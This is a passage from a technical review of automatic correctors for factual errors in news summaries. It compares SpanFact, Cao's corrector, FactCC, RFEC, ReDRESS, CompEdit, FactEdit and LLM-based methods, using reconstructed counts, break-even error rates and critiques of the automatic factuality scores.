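That number is almost certainly FactCC's F1 on the inconsistent class alone. If FactCC flagged 36 of the wrong sentences and 43 of the correct ones, its F1 on that class would be 0.5106 and its balanced accuracy 74.16%, which match both published figures to within rounding. The weaker classifiers in the same table also support this reading. They have balanced accuracies of about 52% and F1 scores of about 0.09, whereas a classifier that calls nearly everything consistent would have a macro F1, the average over both classes, of almost 0.5. The label numbering is also a hint. FactCC's label 1 means "incorrect", according to *Kryściński et al. (2019)*, a documentation page for Repro, a library of published models, and F1 by convention refers to the class labeled 1.

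The figures below compare both on the same measures. All are calculated from the counts in the two papers, and those for FactCC depend on the reconstructed 36 and 43.

| | Plain accuracy | Balanced accuracy | F1, inconsistent class | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never editing | 87.7% | 50.0% | 0 | 0.47 |
| Corrector | 83.7% | 60.9% | 0.32 | 0.61 |
| FactCC | 86.3% | 74.2% | 0.51 | 0.72 |

FactCC is ahead of the corrector on every measure. The test is unfair to the corrector because adding a first name to a correct sentence counts as a false alarm, but this doesn't change the ranking. If only the five edits that made a correct sentence false counted as false alarms, and all 19 edits to wrong sentences still counted as detections, the corrector's balanced accuracy would be 64.8%. Its main weakness, both as a detector and as a corrector, is that it misses more than two thirds of the real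 errors.

Lee and colleagues got nearly the same result when they trained their own BART corrector on swapped names. It edited 15 of the 62 wrong sentences and 14 of the correct ones, which gives a balanced accuracy of 60.5%.

Cao and colleagues claim in their abstract, which the conference's official record reprints, that they outperform earlier models at judging consistency. Anyone who reads only the abstract will therefore get the models' ranking wrong.

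## What later tests found, and how summaries are corrected now

Later teams ran their own correctors on the FactCC test set, which allows a rough comparison with the two models from 2020. Besides their BART corrector trained on swapped names, Lee and colleagues built a faster one, RFEC. It picks the article sentences that most resemble the summary, estimates whether each name or number in the summary is wrong, and replaces the wrong ones with entities from those sentences. Lee and colleagues tested both correctors with the selected sentences and with the whole article. In *Improving Factual Consistency in Summarization with Compression-Based Post-Editing*, Fabbri, Choubey and colleagues (2022) ran two correctors in a row: ReDRESS, which rewrites the whole summary, and CompEdit, which deletes entities missing from the source.

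| Corrector | Wrong sentences fixed (of 62) | Correct sentences spoiled (of 441) | Net gain | Break-even error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpanFact, QA-span | 18 | 3 | 15 | 2.3% |
| SpanFact, auto-regressive | 16 | 4 | 12 | 3.4% |
| Meng Cao's corrector | 11 | 5 | 6 (441 to 447) | 6.0% |
| Lee's BART, selected sentences | 8 | 2 | 6 | 3.4% |
| Lee's BART, whole article | 9 | 7 | 2 | 9.9% |
| RFEC, selected sentences | 7 | 2 | 5 | 3.9% |
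| RFEC, whole article | 6 | 3 | 3 | 6.6% |
| ReDRESS + CompEdit | not reported | not reported | 32 (441 to 473) | unknown |

The SpanFact rows use the count of 446 correct sentences by Dong and colleagues.

The last column gives the error rate below which a corrector does more harm than good. Suppose that a share e of all sentences is wrong, and that the corrector fixes a share r of the wrong sentences and spoils a share c of the correct ones. It helps overall only if

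e · r > (1 − e) · c, which is the same as e > c / (r + c).

Meng Cao's corrector fixed 11 of 62 wrong sentences and introduced errors into 5 of 441 correct ones, so it does more good than harm only when more than 6% of the sentences are wrong. For QA-span, this break-even point is 2.3%. If 30 of 1,000 sentences were wrong, QA-span would fix about 9 and introduce errors into 6 or 7, while Cao's corrector would fix 5 and introduce errors into 11.

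This assumes that both rates hold for other summarizers and that a new error is as bad as an old one. The rates are also uncertain because they depend on only a few spoiled sentences. With five spoiled out of 441, the true rate could be about 0.4% to 2.6%. That uncertainty alone means the break-even point for Cao's corrector could be anywhere between 2% and 13%.

The 2021 survey *The Factual Inconsistency Problem in Abstractive Text Summarization* ranked the two 2020 models in the same order, because Cao's corrector, despite its wider scope, had not beaten SpanFact in human evaluation.

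ReDRESS and CompEdit did much better than either. A net gain of 32 means they fixed at least 32 of the 62 wrong sentences. Nearly all of this came from ReDRESS, since Fabbri and colleagues needed CompEdit for only 2.5% of the edited sentences. They published only the totals, so it's unclear how many correct sentences the pair spoiled, or how much of the original content survived the rewriting.

### Why so few real errors were fixed

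Lee's two models did far better on artificial errors than on real ones, as Cao's had. They gave the right output for about 91% of 3,000 test summaries, half of which had a swapped name. They fixed between 6 and 9 of the 62 real errors.

Goyal and Durrett (2021), in *Annotating and Modeling Fine-grained Factuality in Summarization*, had found the same gap in programs that detect errors. They sorted real and artificial errors by type. In CNN/DailyMail summaries, most real errors came from shortening or merging sentences. One summary said two boys were in critical condition in the U.S. Virgin Islands, but they were in a hospital after a trip there. Rules that swap names rarely produce such errors. In XSum summaries by BART, 60% of the errors were extrinsic, meaning they added information that was not in the source, so the source contained nothing to swap in.

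Goyal and Durrett found that detectors trained on artificial errors scored over 90% on other errors of the same kind, about 75% on the FactCC test set, and 51% to 54% on XSum, where guessing would score 50%. Training on 2,000 hand-labeled XSum summaries raised the XSum score to 79%, but the best of these detectors scored only 56% on CNN/DailyMail. Goyal and Durrett did not test correctors, though they list Meng Cao's method among those that depend on artificial errors.

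### Tests on newer summarizers

The FactCC test set contains only summaries from 2019 or earlier. To test the 2020 methods on later output, other teams rebuilt them and ran them on summaries by BART. The rebuilt versions differ from the originals in ways that affect what the results mean.

Balachandran and colleagues retrained Cao's method on a small version of BART, using the same four kinds of error, and applied it to XSum as well as CNN/DailyMail. They left out SpanFact because its code was not public. With Cao's method, the average FactCC score fell from 75.78 to 49.98 on CNN/DailyMail and from 21.93 to 7.01 on XSum.

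Balachandran and colleagues also used a second score, Ent-DAE, which checks whether the source supports the grammatical links between words in the summary. It went from 74.85 to 74.83 on CNN/DailyMail and stayed at 20.03 on XSum. If the corrector had made a quarter of the CNN/DailyMail summaries false, as the drop in the first score suggests, Ent-DAE should have fallen too.

Li, Li and colleagues (2024) got a much milder result in *Improving Factual Error Correction for Abstractive Summarization via Data Distillation*. They re-implemented both 2020 correctors and ran them on summaries by the large version of BART. Cao's method lowered FactCC from 66.07 to 61.11 on CNN/DailyMail and raised it from 22.69 to 24.81 on XSum. Their four other consistency scores moved in the same directions. This roughly fits the break-even calculation, because most CNN/DailyMail summaries are correct and most XSum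 summaries are not.

In this test, SpanFact lowered all five scores on CNN/DailyMail and four of the five on XSum, whereas Dong and colleagues had reported gains on both datasets with older summarizers.

Two master's students from Li's laboratory also checked corrections of 100 XSum summaries by hand. They judged 66 of the summaries impossible to improve, often because the summary had nothing to do with the article. SpanFact corrected every error in 1.05% of the summaries and Cao's method in 5.26%, which would match 1 and 5 summaries out of 95. FactCloze, which Li and colleagues designed, did so in 18% to 26%, depending on the version.

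Fabbri and colleagues built a variant of SpanFact that blanks out all the entities, as the auto-regressive version does, but has BART write the missing words instead of selecting them from the source. The variant edited 40.5% of BART's XSum summaries, but across all the summaries, the share of entities that appeared in the source rose only from 61.59% to 61.96%.

This happened because the variant had learned from its training data, XSum's reference summaries, to supply names that don't appear in the article. The original SpanFact can't do this, because it either copies from the source or puts the old word back. The result is therefore weaker evidence against SpanFact than against the variant. When Fabbri and colleagues trained only on references whose entities all appear in the source, the share rose to 74.26%.

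### More realistic errors, and deletion

Balachandran and colleagues tried to make training errors more realistic by having a language model write them. They first trained BART to fill a gap in an article sentence, given the rest of the article. Then they blanked out a subject, an object or the relation between them in a reference summary, and had BART rank possible replacements. The highest-ranked ones are likely to be right, so they took those ranked 5th to 15th. Over 90% of the 500 resulting examples they checked contained a false replacement.

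Their corrector, FactEdit, learned to undo these errors, which include wrong verbs as well as wrong names. It had little effect on BART's summaries. FactCC scores fell from 75.78 to 75.49 on CNN/DailyMail and rose from 21.93 to 23.91 on XSum, while Ent-DAE scores rose by less than a point on each. The gains of about 11 and 31 points in the paper's abstract come from another collection, made up mostly of summaries by older systems.

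FactEdit often rewrote correct summaries, so Balachandran and colleagues recommend running a detector first on data like CNN/DailyMail and correcting only what it flags. By the counts reconstructed earlier, FactCC flags 36 of the 62 wrong sentences and 43 of the 441 correct ones. If its flags were unrelated to which sentences Cao's corrector fixes or spoils, correcting only flagged sentences would reduce repairs from 11 to about 6 and the expected number of spoiled sentences from 5 to 0.5. The break-even error rate would fall from 6% to about 1%.

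Training a corrector on better errors doesn't help when the source contains no correct replacement. Fabbri and colleagues give the example of a summary in which oil "languished at $28 a barrel" for much of 2015. The article gave a price of $37.60 for one day and no figure for most of the year. ReDRESS inserted the $37.60, which is in the source but wrong in that sentence. A corrector that deletes words by rule produced the ungrammatical "languished at a for much of the year". CompEdit removed the whole phrase about the price and kept the sentence grammatical.

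To train CompEdit, Fabbri and colleagues first used pairs of long and shortened sentences to train another model to lengthen a sentence by adding entities. They used that model to add entities from the article to reference summaries, then trained CompEdit to remove them. When CompEdit is used, a program marks each entity in a summary that does not appear in the source, and CompEdit rewrites the summary without it.

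On XSum, this correction raised the share of entities found in the source from 61.59% to 80.02%. ROUGE-1 fell from 45.20 to 43.45, but most of that loss came from unsupported content in the references. After Fabbri and colleagues removed unsupported entities from the references, ROUGE-1 was 43.6 both before and after correction.

### How far to trust the automatic scores

Most of these results on newer summarizers depend on automatic scores. In *Reference Matters*, Gao, Wan and colleagues (2023) tested such scores against human corrections. Their annotators read 4,000 machine-written summaries of short everyday conversations and corrected any errors with as few changes as possible. About 40% of the summaries needed correcting.

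A good score should be higher for the corrected version than for the wrong one. FactCC and DAE, the method behind Ent-DAE, each gave both versions the same score in over 90% of pairs. On one of the two datasets, QuestEval, a question-answering score, scored the wrong version higher in 47% of pairs and the corrected version higher in 30%.

FactCC was trained on news articles, so conversations are a hard test for it, but factuality scores have trouble on other material too. Ramprasad and Wallace found that several newer scores rise after a real correction, but often change as much when the summary is only paraphrased or a harmless sentence is added. Asking GPT-4o-mini for a rating worked better, though the model sometimes relied on its own knowledge instead of the source. When the source contradicted well-known facts, it rated the unsupported summary higher in 3.1% of cases, compared with 0.2%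 when the source was accurate.

Neither the unchanged Ent-DAE score nor the large drop in FactCC therefore proves whether Cao's method did any damage. The hand counts are better evidence than either score, although they are small and in several cases the developers did the counting.

Gao and colleagues, who regard the two 2020 papers as the first on correcting summaries, also retrained Cao's method on conversations. They compared each model's edits with those of the annotators. Precision P is the share of the model's edits that match, recall R is the share of the annotators' edits that the model made, and the combined score gives more weight to precision:

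F0.5 = 1.25PR / (0.25P + R).

Three models trained only on errors generated by Cao's rules scored between 4 and 10, where a perfect corrector would score 100. Adding 1,200 hand-checked examples improved four of the six results, with a best score of 15.7. The scoring is strict, because a valid correction gets no credit if the annotator chose different words. Even so, the models almost certainly missed most errors or changed the wrong things.

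Errors generated by Balachandran's method did no better. Gao and colleagues compared the two kinds of training data six times on one of the datasets, and Cao's simple rules gave better results in five. The infilling method may suit news better than conversation, but its advantage over the rules is less certain than Balachandran's results suggest.

Gao and colleagues also trained models to turn each faulty summary into the dataset's reference summary, which may have quite different content. In most cases, these models got the best automatic scores but did badly when compared with the annotators' edits. A corrector can therefore get high automatic scores by replacing a summary instead of correcting it. This is a reason to be cautious about ReDRESS, which edited 62% of BART's XSum summaries.

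### Details that are true but not in the source

Correctors and consistency scores both rely only on the source to judge a summary. Cheung and his students questioned this in *Hallucinated but Factual!*. Of the entities in BART's XSum summaries that were missing from the source, they found that just over half were true, so a corrector that removed all such entities would delete slightly more true details than false or unverifiable ones.

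Maynez and colleagues had already argued that a summary may add background knowledge if the result is better and still accurate, though they noted that researchers disagreed. Whether to add it depends on what the summary is for. A reader new to European politics may need Mr Juncker's title, but an editor who wants to know what a document contains may prefer a summary without it.

To separate true additions from false ones, Cao and colleagues compared two probabilities for each entity e:

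prior(e) = P(e | rest of the summary)

posterior(e) = P(e | rest of the summary, source)

One language model estimates an entity's prior probability without seeing the source article, and another estimates its posterior probability with the article. False additions tended to have low values for both. True additions usually had a high posterior, because the article makes them likely even without mentioning them. To judge a new entity, a classifier finds the 20 hand-labeled entities most similar to it in prior, posterior and whether they appear in the article, and goes by their labels.

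The method classified entities as true or not with 91% accuracy, compared with 81% for checking only whether the entity appears in the source. In a harder test that also required separating entities supported by the source from true ones added by the summary, it detected only 56% of the false or unverifiable entities. Much of the information it relies on seems to have come from the XSum training articles, so it would probably do worse on recent events.

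Cao and colleagues used the classifier to train a better summarizer, not to correct finished summaries. They penalized the summarizer for learning entities that the classifier labeled false. Measured with the same classifier, the share of true entities rose from 82.8% to 90.1%, while ROUGE-1 fell by half a point. The classifier could also help a corrector keep unsupported details that are true. CompEdit had no such classifier, though Fabbri and colleagues noticed that it often failed to delete familiar facts such as the names of world leaders.

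### Correction by large language models

Developers can now correct a summary by prompting a general-purpose language model, without training a corrector on damaged text. In *Correcting Hallucinations in News Summaries*, Vladika, Soydemir and Matthes (2025) tested two such procedures, RARR and Chain-of-Verification (CoVe), mainly with GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. In both, the model writes questions about the summary, answers them using evidence and then revises the summary. RARR's prompts include six worked examples, while CoVe's have none.

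They used 819 news summaries from a dataset whose makers had deliberately altered names and relations, so most of the errors were again artificial. A language model graded the results for factuality out of 100. RARR scored 67 and CoVe 63 with the original article as evidence, compared with 62 and 45 when relying on GPT-4o-mini's own knowledge. Snippets from web searches did not raise RARR's factuality score and helped CoVe only slightly at best.

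CoVe also tended to write something other than a summary. One altered summary said that "biologists" were peering into the distant universe with the James Webb Space Telescope. The correct word was "astronomers", but CoVe replaced the sentence with an explanation of the telescope's purpose and added that it is not suited to biology. RARR usually stayed closer to the original wording, and people who compared ten examples preferred its versions.

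Vladika and colleagues cite FactEdit and the Wikidata method that Yue Dong developed at Google as earlier work on correcting news summaries. Balachandran and colleagues used Cao's 2020 corrector as the baseline for FactEdit, and they describe both 2020 papers as prior work on the same approach.

Vladika and colleagues compared correctors mainly with one another. Xie and Ni (2026), in *Cross-platform epistemic verification for improving factual reliability in AI-generated news summarization*, added a comparison with uncorrected summaries, using 100 from the same dataset. Two language models checked each claim against the article, Wikipedia and web results, and a third rewrote claims that the evidence seemed to contradict. The average factuality score rose from 81 to 82. The system did not change any of the 43 correct summaries, but it raised the score of the 57 altered ones only from 67 to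 69. When Xie and Ni used a different model for the rewriting, it made no edits.

Human raters were more favorable, scoring the corrected summaries 4.08 out of 5 for factual reliability and the originals 3.72. This gap is surprisingly large, since most of the corrected summaries should have been identical to the originals.

Deciding when to edit matters just as much in medicine. In *Hallucination Detection-Guided Preference Optimization for Clinical Summarization*, Seethakantha, Thai and colleagues (2026) had language models turn hospital notes into discharge instructions. Clinicians found 29 unsupported or contradicted statements in the output of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. There were 31 when the model revised its own summaries without help, and 22 when a detector first flagged suspicious passages.

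Seethakantha and colleagues then paired each original summary with its corrected version and trained Llama to prefer the corrected one. This brought the count down to 15, and the model no longer needed a separate correction step. Training it on instructions written by clinicians raised the count to 57. With numbers this small, the difference between 29 and 31 is meaningless and the one between 29 and 22 could be chance, but the drop to 15 is more convincing.

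The value of running a 2020-style corrector today depends on how often current summarizers make errors. Seethakantha and colleagues cite error rates of roughly 40% to 50% for recent language models on benchmarks such as FaithBench, far above the break-even points of 2.3% and 6%. But FaithBench consists of difficult cases, chosen because automatic detectors disagreed about them, so its error rates do not represent everyday use. The rates are also per summary, while the break-even points are per sentence.

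Ramprasad and Wallace point out that language models make different kinds of errors from the older summarizers, so the repair rates are unlikely to carry over either. If such a corrector fixed only 5% of a new model's errors and spoiled 1.1% of its correct sentences, it would add more errors than it removed whenever fewer than 18% of the sentences were wrong.
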